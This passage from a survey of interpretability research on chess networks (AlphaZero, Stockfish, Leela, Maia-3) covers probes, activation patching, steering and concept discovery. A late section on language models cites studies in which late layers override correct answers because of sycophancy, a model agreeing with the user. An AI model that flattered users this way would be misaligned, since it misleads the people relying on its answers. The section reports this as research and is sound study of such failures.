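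They measured variety by entropy. A player who always makes the same move has an entropy of 0 bits, and one who picks each of *n* moves equally often has log<sub>2</sub> *n* bits.

| Players | Entropy of the first move | Equivalent number of equally likely moves |
|---|---|---|
| People, 1400 to 1800 | 0.33 bits | 1.3 |
| People, end of the 20th century | 1.87 bits | 3.7 |
| AlphaZero, before training | 4.32 bits | 20 |
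| AlphaZero, after training (three runs) | 2.76 to 3.02 bits | 7 to 8 |

Only the direction of change can be compared reliably. The program adds random variation to AlphaZero's training games, which keeps its final entropy higher, and the figure for the first four centuries comes from only 135 games.

Separate training runs could also end with different preferences. In the Ruy Lopez opening, Black's third move can be a pawn move (a6) or the knight move that starts the Berlin Defence. Two of four runs gave the pawn move a probability of more than 85%, and the other two gave the Berlin about 90%. Players long considered the Berlin slightly worse, until Kramnik showed how well it worked at the top level.

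McGrath and colleagues see no major difference in quality between the two replies. When two moves are about equally good, training on game results does little to favor either one. The concepts were much more consistent between runs than this choice of opening, as one would expect if the concepts help to predict results and the choice does not.

### Stockfish's own network

Pálsson and Björnsson (2023), in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, compared the two evaluation functions that Stockfish 14.1 still contained, a neural network and a handcrafted formula. They tried to predict the network's score from the formula's 13 terms, using 100,000 positions from a data set generated by Leela.

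They then calculated how much each term contributed to *r*<sup>2</sup>. A term's contribution is how much *r*<sup>2</sup> rises, on average, when the term is added to each possible combination of the others. The table gives the largest contributions. "Winnable" is a correction for endgames in which an advantage is hard to convert.

| Term | Contribution to predicting the network's score | Contribution to predicting the handcrafted score |
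|---|---|---|
| Material | 0.412 | 0.573 |
| Winnable | 0.187 | 0.147 |
| Passed pawns | 0.055 | 0.045 |
| Imbalance | 0.040 | 0.076 |
| Mobility | 0.023 | 0.035 |
| King safety | 0.019 | 0.086 |

These contributions should add up to the *r*<sup>2</sup> for all the terms together. For the handcrafted score, the 13 contributions add up to 1, because that score is the sum of its terms. For the network, they add up to about 0.75, but the text of the paper says that the terms explain less than 50% of the variation in the network's score and gives no reason for the difference. By either figure, the terms leave at least a quarter of the variation unexplained.

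Material makes up about 55% of what the terms explain in the network's score and 57% of the handcrafted score. Pálsson and Björnsson conclude that the network puts less weight on material than the formula does, but this depends on how the figures are read, since the two shares are almost the same. King safety differs much more, at under 3% for the network and nearly 9% for the formula.

They also trained probes on the network's input and on its first hidden layer. They went no deeper because the later layers are small, and the network uses a different set of them depending on how many pieces are left. All the concepts were easier to read from the first layer than from the input. The probes' accuracy for the "winnable" term more than quadrupled. King safety and threats remained hard to read.

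The network does seem to assess attacks on the king, though. Pálsson and Björnsson looked at positions where the two evaluation functions disagreed about which side had a clear advantage. The handcrafted formula often exaggerated the danger when a rook or queen could immediately attack the king, while the network's evaluations were more realistic. They suggest the network has learned a different and better way to judge king safety.

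The network's version of king safety might differ from the handcrafted term and yet be closer to what players mean by it, because the handcrafted term was a programmer's attempt to capture the idea in a formula. To find out, researchers would have to collect experts' judgements of king safety in individual positions and probe the network for those.

The network was also better at spotting forks, mating attacks and pawns about to promote, without search. Pálsson and Björnsson point out that it has no policy head, so a network can learn to detect threats without learning to predict moves. But it may have learned some lookahead from its training data, since Stockfish's early networks learned to predict scores produced by a search.

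### A transformer in which concepts fade

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion from a different kind of network, a transformer built by Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind. The transformer has 270 million weights. It was trained to predict Stockfish's scores for moves, and it plays at grandmaster level without search. It takes in a position and a possible move as a sequence of 79 tokens, or units of text, and has 1,024 activations for each token in each of its 18 layers.

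Lomasov and colleagues took six themes from the Strategic Test Suite, a collection of 1,500 puzzles that experts have sorted by strategic idea. One theme is the knight outpost, a square where a knight has a pawn's support and enemy pawns can't easily drive it away. They trained three types of probe at layers 2, 5, 10 and 15:

- a sparse concept vector, which tries to give positions with the theme a higher score than positions without it
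- logistic regression, which estimates the probability that a position has the theme
- a small neural network that reads all 79 tokens, whereas the other two read only the last one

In the early layers, the best probes were right up to about 85% of the time. By layer 15, accuracy was usually between 50% (chance) and 65%. Lomasov and colleagues describe the later layers as "alien" and conclude that the model becomes less human-like as it becomes more capable.

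The experiment compares layers within one network, so it can't test Chris Olah's suggestion that human concepts fade in networks that surpass human ability, which requires comparing networks of different strengths. Layers are successive stages of one calculation, so layer 2 is not a weaker player than layer 15.

### The drop on shuffled starting positions

Lomasov and colleagues also tested the probes on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start of the game, so that players can't rely on memorized openings. Experts labelled 240 positions from strong players' games, 40 for each theme. The paper says that accuracy fell by 10 to 20% when probes trained on standard chess were tested on these positions. Its own results show smaller drops, given here in percentage points:

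| Theme | Sparse concept vector | Logistic regression | Network reading all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advancing the a-, b- and c-pawns | 6.8 | 4.5 | 7.3 |
| Advancing the f-, g- and h-pawns | 8.8 | 6.8 | 6.1 |
| Control of the centre | 4.3 | 1.5 | 5.3 |
| Knight outposts | 11.2 | 11.7 | 9.2 |
| Open files and diagonals | 7.1 | 9.5 | 6.4 |
| Pawn play in the centre | 11.1 | 9.3 | 10.0 |

The average drop is 7.6 points, and only four of the 18 drops reach 10. If the claim meant a percentage of the original accuracy, ten of the 18 would reach 10%, but the largest would be only about 15%. With 40 positions for each theme, chance alone could move a result by several points.

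Lomasov and colleagues take the drop as evidence that the transformer relies on memorized patterns. Its much weaker play in Chess960 fits this explanation. But the probes were trained on standard positions, so they may rely on features that accompany a theme there but not in Chess960. Some drop would then be likely even if the transformer represented the theme equally well in both.

Probes trained only on Chess960 positions often did even worse. Lomasov and colleagues suggest that these positions are harder for the transformer to interpret, but the probes also had very few training examples.

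### Why AlphaZero's late layers look different

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues used puzzles from the same test suite to check a method for finding new concepts in AlphaZero. They looked for a sparse vector that gives positions with a theme a higher score than positions without it. On new positions, the ordering was right in 92% of comparisons at layers 19, 20 and 21, and in 90% at layer 23, all of which are close to the network's outputs. For Stockfish's terms, it was right in 73% to 77%.

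One study therefore found that strategic themes were easy to read near the end of a network, while the other found that they had nearly vanished. The results may differ partly because the studies measured success differently, and comparing two positions is easier than classifying one. Suppose that scores for positions with and without a theme follow normal distributions with the same spread, and that positions with the theme score two standard deviations higher on average. A position with the theme then scores higher than one without it 92% of the time, but the best cut-off classifies only 84% of positions correctly.

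Conversely, an accuracy of 65% corresponds to about 71% of comparisons. The choice of measure could therefore explain 6 to 8 points of the difference, which is 25 points or more. Even this explanation may not apply to all the results, because Lomasov and colleagues adapted their concept vectors from Schut and colleagues and don't say exactly how they measured the vectors' accuracy.

The choice of token may matter more. The transformer produces its output from the last token, so in late layers that token needs to hold only what is relevant to scoring one move. Facts about the rest of the position could remain in the other 78 tokens. The probe that read every token should have found them, but it was a poor test because it had to combine the tokens with the same weights for all 1,024 activations. It did worse than the other probes even in early layers, where the information was clearly present.

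There is some evidence against this explanation too. Layer 20 of AlphaZero is in the value head and has only 64 activations, which the network uses to produce a single number. The themes were still readable there in 92% of comparisons, so being close to an output is evidently not enough to remove them.

The two networks also learned from different material, AlphaZero from the results of its own games and the transformer from Stockfish's scores. It isn't obvious why training on Stockfish's scores should make strategic themes disappear from late layers. The choice of examples without a theme could also matter, because a knight outpost is easier to tell from an ordinary position than from another strategic puzzle.

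The studies contradict each other less directly than they seem to. Schut and colleagues did not report results for early layers, so they can't show whether the themes had already become harder to read by layer 19. McGrath and colleagues found that some concepts fade in AlphaZero's later layers. The studies disagree about how far strategic themes fade, most likely because of where the transformer was probed. Running the same probes on the same positions at every layer of both networks, and on more of the transformer's tokens, would settle much of the disagreement.

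### Having a concept and using it

A network may not use all the information that probes find in it. In a thesis on explaining game-playing programs, *Útskýringar fyrir Gervigreinda Leikjaspilunar Agenta*, Pálsson (2024) found only a moderate correlation between how well probes could read a concept and how important the concept was.

Jessica Forde, Charles Lovering and colleagues examined this gap in two 2022 studies of AlphaZero-style programs for Hex. In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagons, and each tries to connect two opposite sides. A player's two stones are as good as connected if two empty cells each touch both stones, because when the opponent takes one cell, the player can take the other.

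In Hex, a player can sometimes connect two stones through either of two empty cells. A probe can test whether a network's activations distinguish such a pair of stones from an unconnected one. A behavioural test shows the program a position in which the opponent has just taken one of the two cells, and checks whether the program takes the other. Forde, Lovering and colleagues used both kinds of test for Hex concepts.

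They found that the search discovers concepts before the network learns to encode them, which makes sense because the policy head learns to imitate the search. A program can therefore act on a concept that probes can't find in its network.

They also found that concepts about short-term endgame planning were easiest to read in the final layers, and those about long-term planning in the middle layers. If chess networks are similar, long-term strategic themes should become somewhat harder to read towards the output. Lomasov and colleagues found this pattern, although their probes did best in early layers.

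Even when a network uses the information a probe has found, that information may not be the concept the researchers meant, as in the earlier example of a king that looks exposed but is safe. Testing the probe on new positions won't reveal the mismatch if the same features occur together there too.

Such concepts are hard to separate by changing the position. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen that can't move away because it shields its king from check. Moving the queen to safety would also expose the king. Researchers can change the activations directly, but they risk creating a combination that no real position would produce, and the network's response to it may mean little.

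A failed probe proves even less, because the probe can miss information that the layer contains. Suppose a layer has one activation for each square, which is high when the opponent's queen stands there and can be captured. Together, these 64 activations show whether the player can take the queen. A sparse probe might use only the activations for the squares where this happens most often, and so miss captures on the others.

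Probes also find only the concepts that researchers think to test for. McGrath and colleagues used another method that needs no list of concepts and sorts a layer's activations into recurring patterns. It produced 36 patterns for each layer, or 720 in all. Some were easy to recognize, such as one in the third layer that showed how many enemy pieces could move to each square. Most of those in the later layers remain unexplained. They may be concepts that people lack, mixtures of familiar ones, or nothing that a player would call a concept.

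## Altering the activations to see what the network uses

Researchers alter a network's activations to test whether it uses the information that probes find. Most of these experiments use Leela's network without search.

### Three interventions on one position

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) illustrates its method with a position in which White wins by giving up a knight. The knight moves to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook moves from d4 to h4, giving checkmate.

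Jenner and colleagues studied a Leela network that is a transformer with 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14, and 768 activations per layer for each of the 64 squares. Each layer has 24 attention heads, which carry information between squares. For every pair of squares, a head computes an attention weight that sets how much information passes between them. Leela scores a move using only the final activations on the squares where the piece starts and lands. The researchers guessed that it might also store information about later moves on the squares those moves involve.

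They tested this with activation patching:

1. They make a small change to the position, here on the square h6, so that Leela no longer favours the knight move.
2. They run Leela on the changed position and record its activations.
3. They run Leela on the original position, but at one layer they replace one square's activations with the recorded ones.
4. They let the remaining layers run as usual and measure how far the probability of the knight move falls.

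If the probability falls a lot, the replaced activations held information that Leela needed. In the early layers, h6 mattered most, because it was the only square where the two positions differed. In the late layers it was g6, where the knight lands. In the middle layers it was h4, the square the rook would reach two plies later.

Ablation removes part of the network's computation instead of replacing it. For example, researchers can set the attention weight that carries information from h4 to g6 to zero and see how Leela performs without it. In steering, they add a fixed direction to the activations. They might choose a direction that makes Leela favour threats and check whether the knight sacrifice becomes more likely.

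Any of these changes can have side effects, so *The Weight of Silence* (2026) treats a single type of intervention as weak evidence and applies six types to the chess model it examines.

### How Leela represents its own later moves

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept the roughly 22,500 that a stronger Leela network solved and a weaker one did not. They also chose the changed positions by computer, looking for small changes that strongly affected the stronger network's choice but hardly affected the weaker one's. A simple habit, such as taking any undefended piece, should show up in both networks, so this selection favours whatever the stronger network does beyond such habits.

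They measured effects in log odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of the correct move. At layer 10, patching the square of the player's next move (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect in each puzzle from any square not involved in the change or in the player's two moves averaged only 0.55.

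One attention head, L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12), often carries information from the square of the later move to the square of the immediate one. Setting the one attention weight between those squares to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, enough to reduce a probability from 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect. The whole network computes about 1.5 million such weights for each position.

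Jenner and colleagues also found other heads whose attention weights resemble the way pieces move: 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. When the player's next move would be with a rook, they cut the rook heads' connections out of the square where it would land. This kind of cut lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the tested puzzles. Cutting the same connections in heads for other pieces did little. The rook heads therefore seem to help determine what a rook would do on a square it has not reached yet.

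They also trained a probe that uses pairs of squares. It predicted where the player's next move would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

A player solving the example would also picture the rook on h4 before moving the knight, so this is a human idea that Leela represents and uses. But the puzzles were hard ones that Leela had solved, and the results may not hold for ordinary positions. The opponent's reply captured the piece that had just moved in 83% of these puzzles, compared with 47% of the original set, and the effects were weaker when it did not. Altering the activations on the square of the opponent's reply had little effect of its own. This may be because the reply was usually obvious, or because suppressing the opponent's best reply does not make the player's first move look worse.

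### Longer lines and alternatives

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) applied the same methods to longer puzzles and found effects from the fifth and seventh plies (the player's third and fourth moves). The seventh ply was near the limit, since a probe could predict its square only slightly better than a probe trained on a random network.

The effect of a later move depended on the pattern of moves before it. The fifth ply had a strong effect when the opponent had just captured a piece on the square the player had moved it to. It had almost no effect when the player used it to recapture on the square the opponent had just moved to. The same patterns mattered at different points in a line, which suggests that Leela reuses one mechanism. But L12H12 mattered more in lines that end in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, mattered more in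 lines that don't.

Jenner and colleagues had followed only one line per position. To see whether Leela compares lines, Cruz collected 609 puzzles in which Leela gave two good first moves about equal probability. Patching the square of the player's second move in one line often made Leela more likely to start the other line, as one would expect if Leela compares the two.

Cruz could not determine whether Leela is planning or using sophisticated pattern matching. The interventions show which squares matter and where information travels, but nobody has written out the calculation that turns this information into a choice of move.

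### Solutions that disappear before the output

Even a full description of the look-ahead might not be enough to predict Leela's move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Elias Sandmann, Sebastian Lapuschkin and Wojciech Samek examined what Leela would play if its calculation stopped early. They used the logit lens, which switches off all the layers after a given point and passes the result to the policy head.

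The top moves at each layer make some sense to a chess player. One of their puzzles uses the same idea as the earlier example. Black gives up a knight on g3 so that a rook can give mate on the h-file. Before the first layer, Leela's top moves are queen moves. In the early layers they are captures, in layers 9 and 10 a queen check that loses the queen, and in layer 12 a rook move. The knight sacrifice is the top move at some points in between, and its final probability is 87.5%.

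In other puzzles, Leela loses the solution along the way. In this one, Black can force mate in two by sacrificing the queen on f1:

| Last layer used | Queen takes f1 (forces mate) | Queen retreats to c8 (loses) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.7% | 0.02% |
| 6 | 47.9% | 0.02% |
| 11 | 60.3% | 0.06% |
| 12 | 88.3% | 0.07% |
| 13 | 30.6% | 2.4% |
| 14 (output) | 5.8% | 37.0% |

Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle forgotten if the correct first move is the top choice at some earlier layer but not at the output. They used selection rules like those of Jenner and colleagues, and also required Leela to find the rest of the solution after the correct first move. They found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that Leela solved. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and Leela plays a quiet move instead in 68.3%.

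In the table, queen takes f1 already has a probability of 45.7% after layer 0, which is far too early for the look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues found. Early layers favor captures, and 77.9% of the solutions are captures, so one objection is that the early layers may have found some of these moves by luck and that re-evaluating them in later layers was correct.

Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles. Patching gave a similar pattern with somewhat smaller effects, and probes predicted the player's next move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. In the queen sacrifice, setting the single weight in L12H12 to zero reduced the solution's remaining probability from 5.8% to 1.0%.

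They also took 2,068 puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and the solution was still the top choice at layer 13. Cutting the weight in L12H12 stopped the solution from being the top choice in 29.9% of them. Cutting the matching weight in a second head as well raised this to 44.4%, compared with 7.5% when they cut other strong connections in the two heads. Look-ahead is therefore necessary for many of the discarded solutions. These figures are lower limits because information can travel by other routes, but the network may have guessed some of the remaining solutions.

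### A preference for safe moves

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favour safe play. To measure this, they used the terms of Stockfish 8's handcrafted evaluation, as McGrath and colleagues had done for their probes. For each term *c* and each layer, they calculated:

Δ*c* = Σ *p*(*m*) × (*c* after move *m* − *c* before it)

Here *p*(*m*) is the probability that the layer gives to move *m*. Suppose a layer gives 70% probability to a move that improves king safety by 10 centipawns and 30% to one that worsens it by 20. The layer's preference for king safety is then 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = +1 centipawn.

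Across 10,000 positions from computer games, the early and middle layers favoured moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. The late layers gave more weight to protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

This is only a correlation, so they steered against it. For each term, they calculated the direction in the activations that most increases Leela's preference for it, averaged over positions from ordinary games. They then changed every square's activations *h* at one layer to:

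*h* + α × *L* × *v*

where *v* is the direction with length 1, *L* is the average length of the activations at that layer, and α sets the strength. A negative α pushes Leela away from the preference.

The best setting reduced the emphasis on countering the opponent's threats at layer 13, with a strength of α = −0.5. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, Leela newly solved 519 and failed 129 that it had solved before, raising its success rate from 88.6% to 92.5%. Choosing the strength on half of the puzzles and testing it on the other half barely reduced the gain, and steering along random directions helped much less. Steering recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles that had played no part in choosing the setting.

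This is good evidence that something like caution contributes to the lost solutions, but caution may not explain the full 71.7%. With the same steering, Leela also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the general set that it had not solved at any layer without it. So part of the steering's effect is probably a general push towards aggressive moves, which are usually right in puzzles.

The steering might also just favour captures and checks, however risky they are. In 98.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution starts with a capture, a check or a sacrifice. Sandmann and colleagues found that terms which separate such moves from others tended to steer better. But three of the four safety terms steered better than this tendency predicted, and the fourth, for the player's own king safety, did only slightly better than predicted.

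Stockfish's terms are also only proxies for whatever Leela represents. The researchers themselves grouped four of them as measures of safety, and the terms measure the position after a single move. A player would call it safe to sacrifice a queen for a forced mate, but a term that counts threats after one move may not score it as safe.

### What training and search would have chosen

Leela's policy head learns to imitate a search, and that search might favour the wrong move in these puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues tested this by running the search used in Leela's training on each puzzle. On average, the search gave the solution 93.1% of its visits, and the solution had the most visits in 99.4% of the forgotten puzzles. So if these positions had occurred in training, the loss would have pushed the policy head towards the right move.

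They most likely never occurred. Leela seems to have learned a habit that works in ordinary games and applied it where it doesn't work. The last layer is useful overall. In the puzzles Leela solved, the policy at layer 13 would have found the right move only 76.7% of the time.

When Leela plays as a full engine, search usually corrects the mistake. The table shows how often Leela played the solution in the forgotten puzzles, depending on how many positions it could examine. The last column shows the results of the same search using move probabilities from layer 13.

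| Positions examined | Normal network | Move probabilities from layer 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

Someone who plays against Leela when it uses a normal search would therefore rarely notice the problem. It matters more for research on the network without search, because the network can have a mechanism for finding the right move and still play a different one.

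### Splitting the network into features

The safety experiments started from a list of human concepts. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead let a program find features in BT4, a newer Leela network. Because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, they trained replacement layers that imitate Leela's own layers but use only a few features at a time from a large set. This encourages each feature to have one meaning.

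Three chess players then looked at where features were active and rated how consistent the pattern was, on a scale from 1 to 5. Features from the layers that process each square separately scored 4.15 on average, those from the attention layers 3.73, and ordinary neurons 2.05. A high score means the players could see what the examples had in common, but it doesn't show that Leela uses the feature.

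Lin and colleagues also wrote rules for some features and checked them by computer. Precision is the share of a feature's activations that fit its rule, and recall is the share of rule-fitting cases in which the feature was active.

| What the feature appears to mark | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| The player's own pawns | 100% | 100% |
| Enemy pieces that a pawn can capture | 97.0% | 86.6% |
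| Squares where the enemy queen threatens mate in one | 67.0% | 10.0% |
| Squares of the same colour as the player's king's square | 100% | 8.6% |

The match is best for simple facts about the board. Low recall may mean that Leela divides an idea into finer cases than the rule does. A feature that detects only some mating threats could be useful to Leela without matching any concept that players have named.

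To see what the features do, Lin and colleagues altered them in a position where White can mate in one move by taking the h7 pawn with the queen. White's bishop on d3 protects the queen there, and Black's knight on g7 blocks the rook on f7 from recapturing. Leela gave the mate only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for taking the knight with a pawn and 26.1% for another capture.

| Intervention | Probability of the mating move |
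|---|---|
| None | 28.8% |
| Cut the links that carry the bishop's control from d3 to h7 in three features | 23.4% |
| Steer strongly against the same three features | 0.7% |
| Copy the feature for "covered by the enemy rook" from g7 to h7 | 9.3% |
| Remove the feature that marks White's pawn on g2 | 90.6% |
| Take the g2 pawn off the board | 91.7% |

The bishop and rook features have recognizable meanings, and they affect Leela's choice as a player would expect. If the bishop doesn't control h7, or if the rook does, taking on h7 no longer gives mate.

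The g2 pawn is a surprise because it has nothing to do with the mate, but Lin and colleagues point out that it protects White's queen on h3. When they removed the pawn feature, a feature connected with exchanging queens became 37% weaker. They conclude that Leela overrates White's defensive security and so gives too little weight to the immediate win.

Their follow-up tests support this explanation only weakly. Steering directly against the queen-exchange feature raised the probability of the mate by 3.6 percentage points, while removing the pawn feature raised it by about 62. A second effect they tested, a threat from Black's rook that Leela would then register on g7, lowered the probability of the pawn capture by about 3 points. The pawn feature clearly matters, but how it leads to the wrong move is still mostly unexplained.

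Across many positions, Lin and colleagues found that Leela's two most likely moves depended on largely separate sets of features, with an average overlap of 7%. The overlap fell to 1.6% when Leela strongly preferred one of the moves. This fits Cruz's evidence that Leela considers different lines side by side.

### The same network at different levels of skill

Leela is built to always play well, so the experiments on it can't show how a network's calculation changes with skill. Maia-3, which predicts human moves, takes a player's rating as an input. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) varied this rating from 700 to 2500 in steps of 100 without changing any weights.

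At each rating, Litman ablated each of the network's 128 attention heads in turn and measured the change in the score of a chosen move. The average depth of the heads that matter is:

depth = Σ (layer number × total effect in that layer) / Σ (total effect in that layer)

If the heads in layer 2 have a total effect of 3 and those in layer 6 have a total effect of 1, the depth is (2 × 3 + 6 × 1) / 4 = 3. If the effect in layer 6 grows to 3, the depth becomes 4, even though the effect in layer 2 stays the same.

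Litman started with forks that attack the king and queen at the same time. Between ratings of 700 and 2500, the depth rose at every step, by a total of 0.88 layers for knight forks and 0.52 to 0.55 layers for forks by pawns, bishops and rooks, in the eight-layer network. It also rose for quiet moves and blunders, though by only 0.21 to 0.32 layers for blunders. Maia-3 becomes less likely to choose these blunders as the rating rises, so growing confidence in a move can't explain the shift.

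For knight forks, a head in layer 2 that seems to focus on valuable pieces had about the same effect at every rating. As the rating rose, two heads in layers 5 and 7 became four to eight times as influential, and together accounted for 30% of the total effect at 2500. The head in layer 5 follows the geometry of knight moves and is most active where a knight could fork a valuable piece and another piece. Maia-3 seems to add specialized calculations to a general one when it is set to play like a stronger player.

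Litman compares this with evidence that human players plan further ahead as they gain experience. The analogy is uncertain, because a deeper layer does not necessarily look further ahead in the game. Solutions to mate-in-three puzzles did not shift clearly more than solutions to mate-in-one puzzles, and sacrifices shifted no more than other moves in the same positions. Maia-3 also learned from human games, so the result concerns how a network imitates stronger people and can't show whether networks beyond human strength keep human concepts.

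### Effects on the evaluation

These researchers judged their interventions by the moves the network preferred. Their results show almost nothing about how the interventions change the value head's estimate, although the value head takes its input from the same shared layers as the policy head. The experiments therefore do not show whether king safety contributes to Leela's evaluation.

Sandmann and colleagues did examine the value head's estimates in the forgotten puzzles, without intervening. In 97.0% of them, it gave a better chance of winning after the solution than after the move that Leela chose. This makes it sound as if the value head sees the win that the policy head misses, but the comparison uses positions in which someone has already played the move. At the start of the puzzle, the value head misses the win too:

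| Puzzles | Chance of winning at the start | Chance of winning after the solution's first move |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 21.6% | 75.6% |
| Solved | 63.0% | 88.6% |

Leela's estimate of Black's chance of winning is 1.4% before the queen sacrifice on f1 and 99.8% after it. Someone who saw only the first evaluation would conclude that Black was lost. Playing the sacrifice and evaluating the new position would reveal the win, and search does this automatically.

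The starting figure is low because Leela gives the solution a low probability. The value of a position under a given way of playing should equal the average value of the positions that follow, with each move weighted by its probability. For the forgotten puzzles, this average is a 23.0% chance of winning, close to the value head's 21.6%. The solution contributes most of this average, about 12.8 percentage points, because Leela gives it a probability of 16.9% on average and the chance of winning afterwards is 75.7%.

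The match holds only on average. For the queen sacrifice, the same calculation gives about 6%, not 1.4%. Still, the average match suggests that when the bare network scores a winning position low, the score may reflect how unlikely Leela is to choose the winning move, which differs from a player's judgement that the position is bad.

### The case for similar failures in language models

Sandmann and colleagues think language models could fail in the same way. Nearly all models learn by reducing their average error over many examples, so they pick up habits that are usually right. If a model also computes an answer that conflicts with such a habit, and the conflict arises late in the network, the habit may determine the output.

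They cite two studies in which a language model's middle layers contain the right answer but its late layers replace it. In one, this happened when the prompt included false examples. In the other, the cause was sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user.

Leela's search usually corrects its mistakes, but a language model that answers directly has no search to correct its own. Some language models learn from a form of search, in which they write many attempts at a problem and training rewards the ones that reach the right answer. But a strong habit could keep a model from ever trying the right approach, and training would then have no successful attempts to reward.

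The chess results support this argument only by showing that such failures are possible. Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in every Leela network they tested, but ran the steering and ablation experiments on just one. Its layers rescale their activations at a different point from those of most modern language models, and no Leela network with the more common design exists for comparison. Chess puzzles are also an unusual test, because people select positions where the obvious or cautious move is wrong. Sandmann and colleagues leave open whether similar habits override correct solutions in tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

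## Finding concepts people lack and teaching them to grandmasters

A probe can find only concepts that researchers already have in mind. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack, then tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

### What people know and what machines know

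Schut and colleagues picture chess knowledge as two overlapping circles, H for what people know and M for what the machine knows. The overlap holds ideas that both have, such as material. Outside it are the knowledge only people have and the knowledge only the machine has, which is written M−H. Most research on neural networks has studied the overlap.

A machine might outplay people because it calculates more, because it reasons in new ways with familiar knowledge, or because it has knowledge that people lack. The researchers set aside calculation and call the other two "superhuman knowledge". A concept in M−H may therefore be a new use of familiar knowledge. AlphaGo's move 37, their best-known example, may have been one.

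### Turning a plan into a direction

The method assumes that AlphaZero represents a concept as a direction in the activations of one layer. As in a sparse linear probe, the direction is a list of weights *v* that turns a position's activations *z* into a score, *v*·*z*. A probe needs positions that people have labelled, but here AlphaZero's search takes the place of the labels:

1. The researchers take positions from AlphaZero's games where two versions of the network, 75 Elo points apart, prefer different moves. The best move in these positions probably depends on something AlphaZero learned late in training.
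2. AlphaZero searches each position. The researchers record the line it prefers and a line it looked at but rated lower or visited less.
3. They look for the sparsest *v* that gives the preferred line the higher score at every depth.

Written out, the problem is to minimize

|*v*<sub>1</sub>| + |*v*<sub>2</sub>| + … subject to *v*·*z*<sub>t</sub><sup>+</sup> ≥ *v*·*z*<sub>t</sub><sup>−</sup> for every *t* up to *T*

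where *z*<sub>t</sub><sup>+</sup> and *z*<sub>t</sub><sup>−</sup> are the activations *t* plies into the preferred and rejected lines. Taken literally, a list of zeros would satisfy every condition, so a working program has to require some minimum difference between the two scores.

Suppose a layer had only three activations, with values (4, 1, 7) in the preferred line and (4, 3, 2) in the rejected one. The weights (0, 0, 1) score the preferred line higher, 7 to 2, but so do the weights (0, −1, 0), with scores of −1 and −3. A second rejected line with activations (5, 2, 8) would rule out the first set of weights, which score it 8, but not the second, which score it −2. The researchers therefore add rejected lines that branch off at later points in the preferred line.

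Some plans work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece. For these, the researchers reverse the inequality, requiring the preferred line to contain less of the concept. They exclude pairs of lines with similar values and visit counts, since AlphaZero's choice between them may be arbitrary.

A single plan gives far fewer comparisons than a layer has activations, so some direction will nearly always separate the lines being compared, even if no general concept distinguishes them. A direction is therefore evidence of a concept only if it also works in other positions.

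### Can a weaker network learn it?

For each candidate, the researchers looked for prototypes, which are other positions where the same weights score AlphaZero's preferred line above a rejected one. They used some for teaching and kept the rest for testing.

The teacher was the fully trained AlphaZero network, and the student was a copy from earlier in training. They chose the latest copy whose top move matched the teacher's in less than 20% of the prototypes, so the student understood chess but apparently not the concept. Training then adjusted the student's move probabilities π<sub>s</sub> towards the teacher's, π<sub>t</sub>, by minimizing

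Σ KL(π<sub>t</sub>(*x*), π<sub>s</sub>(*x*))

over the teaching positions *x*. KL is a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and it is zero when they are identical.

After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, students agreed with the teacher on unseen prototypes about as often as networks that had trained by self-play for 10,000 to 250,000 steps. Students that learned from random positions in AlphaZero's games improved less. But students that learned from prototypes also improved more when tested on random positions. The prototypes seem to be good teaching material in general, so part of the gain may not come from the particular concept.

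This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. That figure comes from the rule for choosing a student, so it isn't the share that students failed to learn. Presumably, for most candidates, even early copies of the network already found the teacher's move too often to qualify as students.

### Is it missing from human games?

The next filter compared the concepts with human play. The researchers ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network, and extracted the main patterns in each set of activations. They then tried to rebuild each concept's weights from *k* patterns from AlphaZero's games, and separately from *k* patterns from the grandmasters' games. A concept passed only if the patterns from AlphaZero's games gave the smaller error for every *k* tested.

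This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Out of every 1,000 candidates, 24 would pass the first filter and about 17 would pass both.

A direction counts as "novel" here if it fits AlphaZero's games better than grandmasters' games. A plan that grandmasters know but avoid, perhaps because it is too hard to calculate during a game, could also count as novel.

The researchers also compared the two kinds of game as a whole. They used 17,184 positions to calculate the rank of the activations, which is the number of independent directions in which the activations vary.

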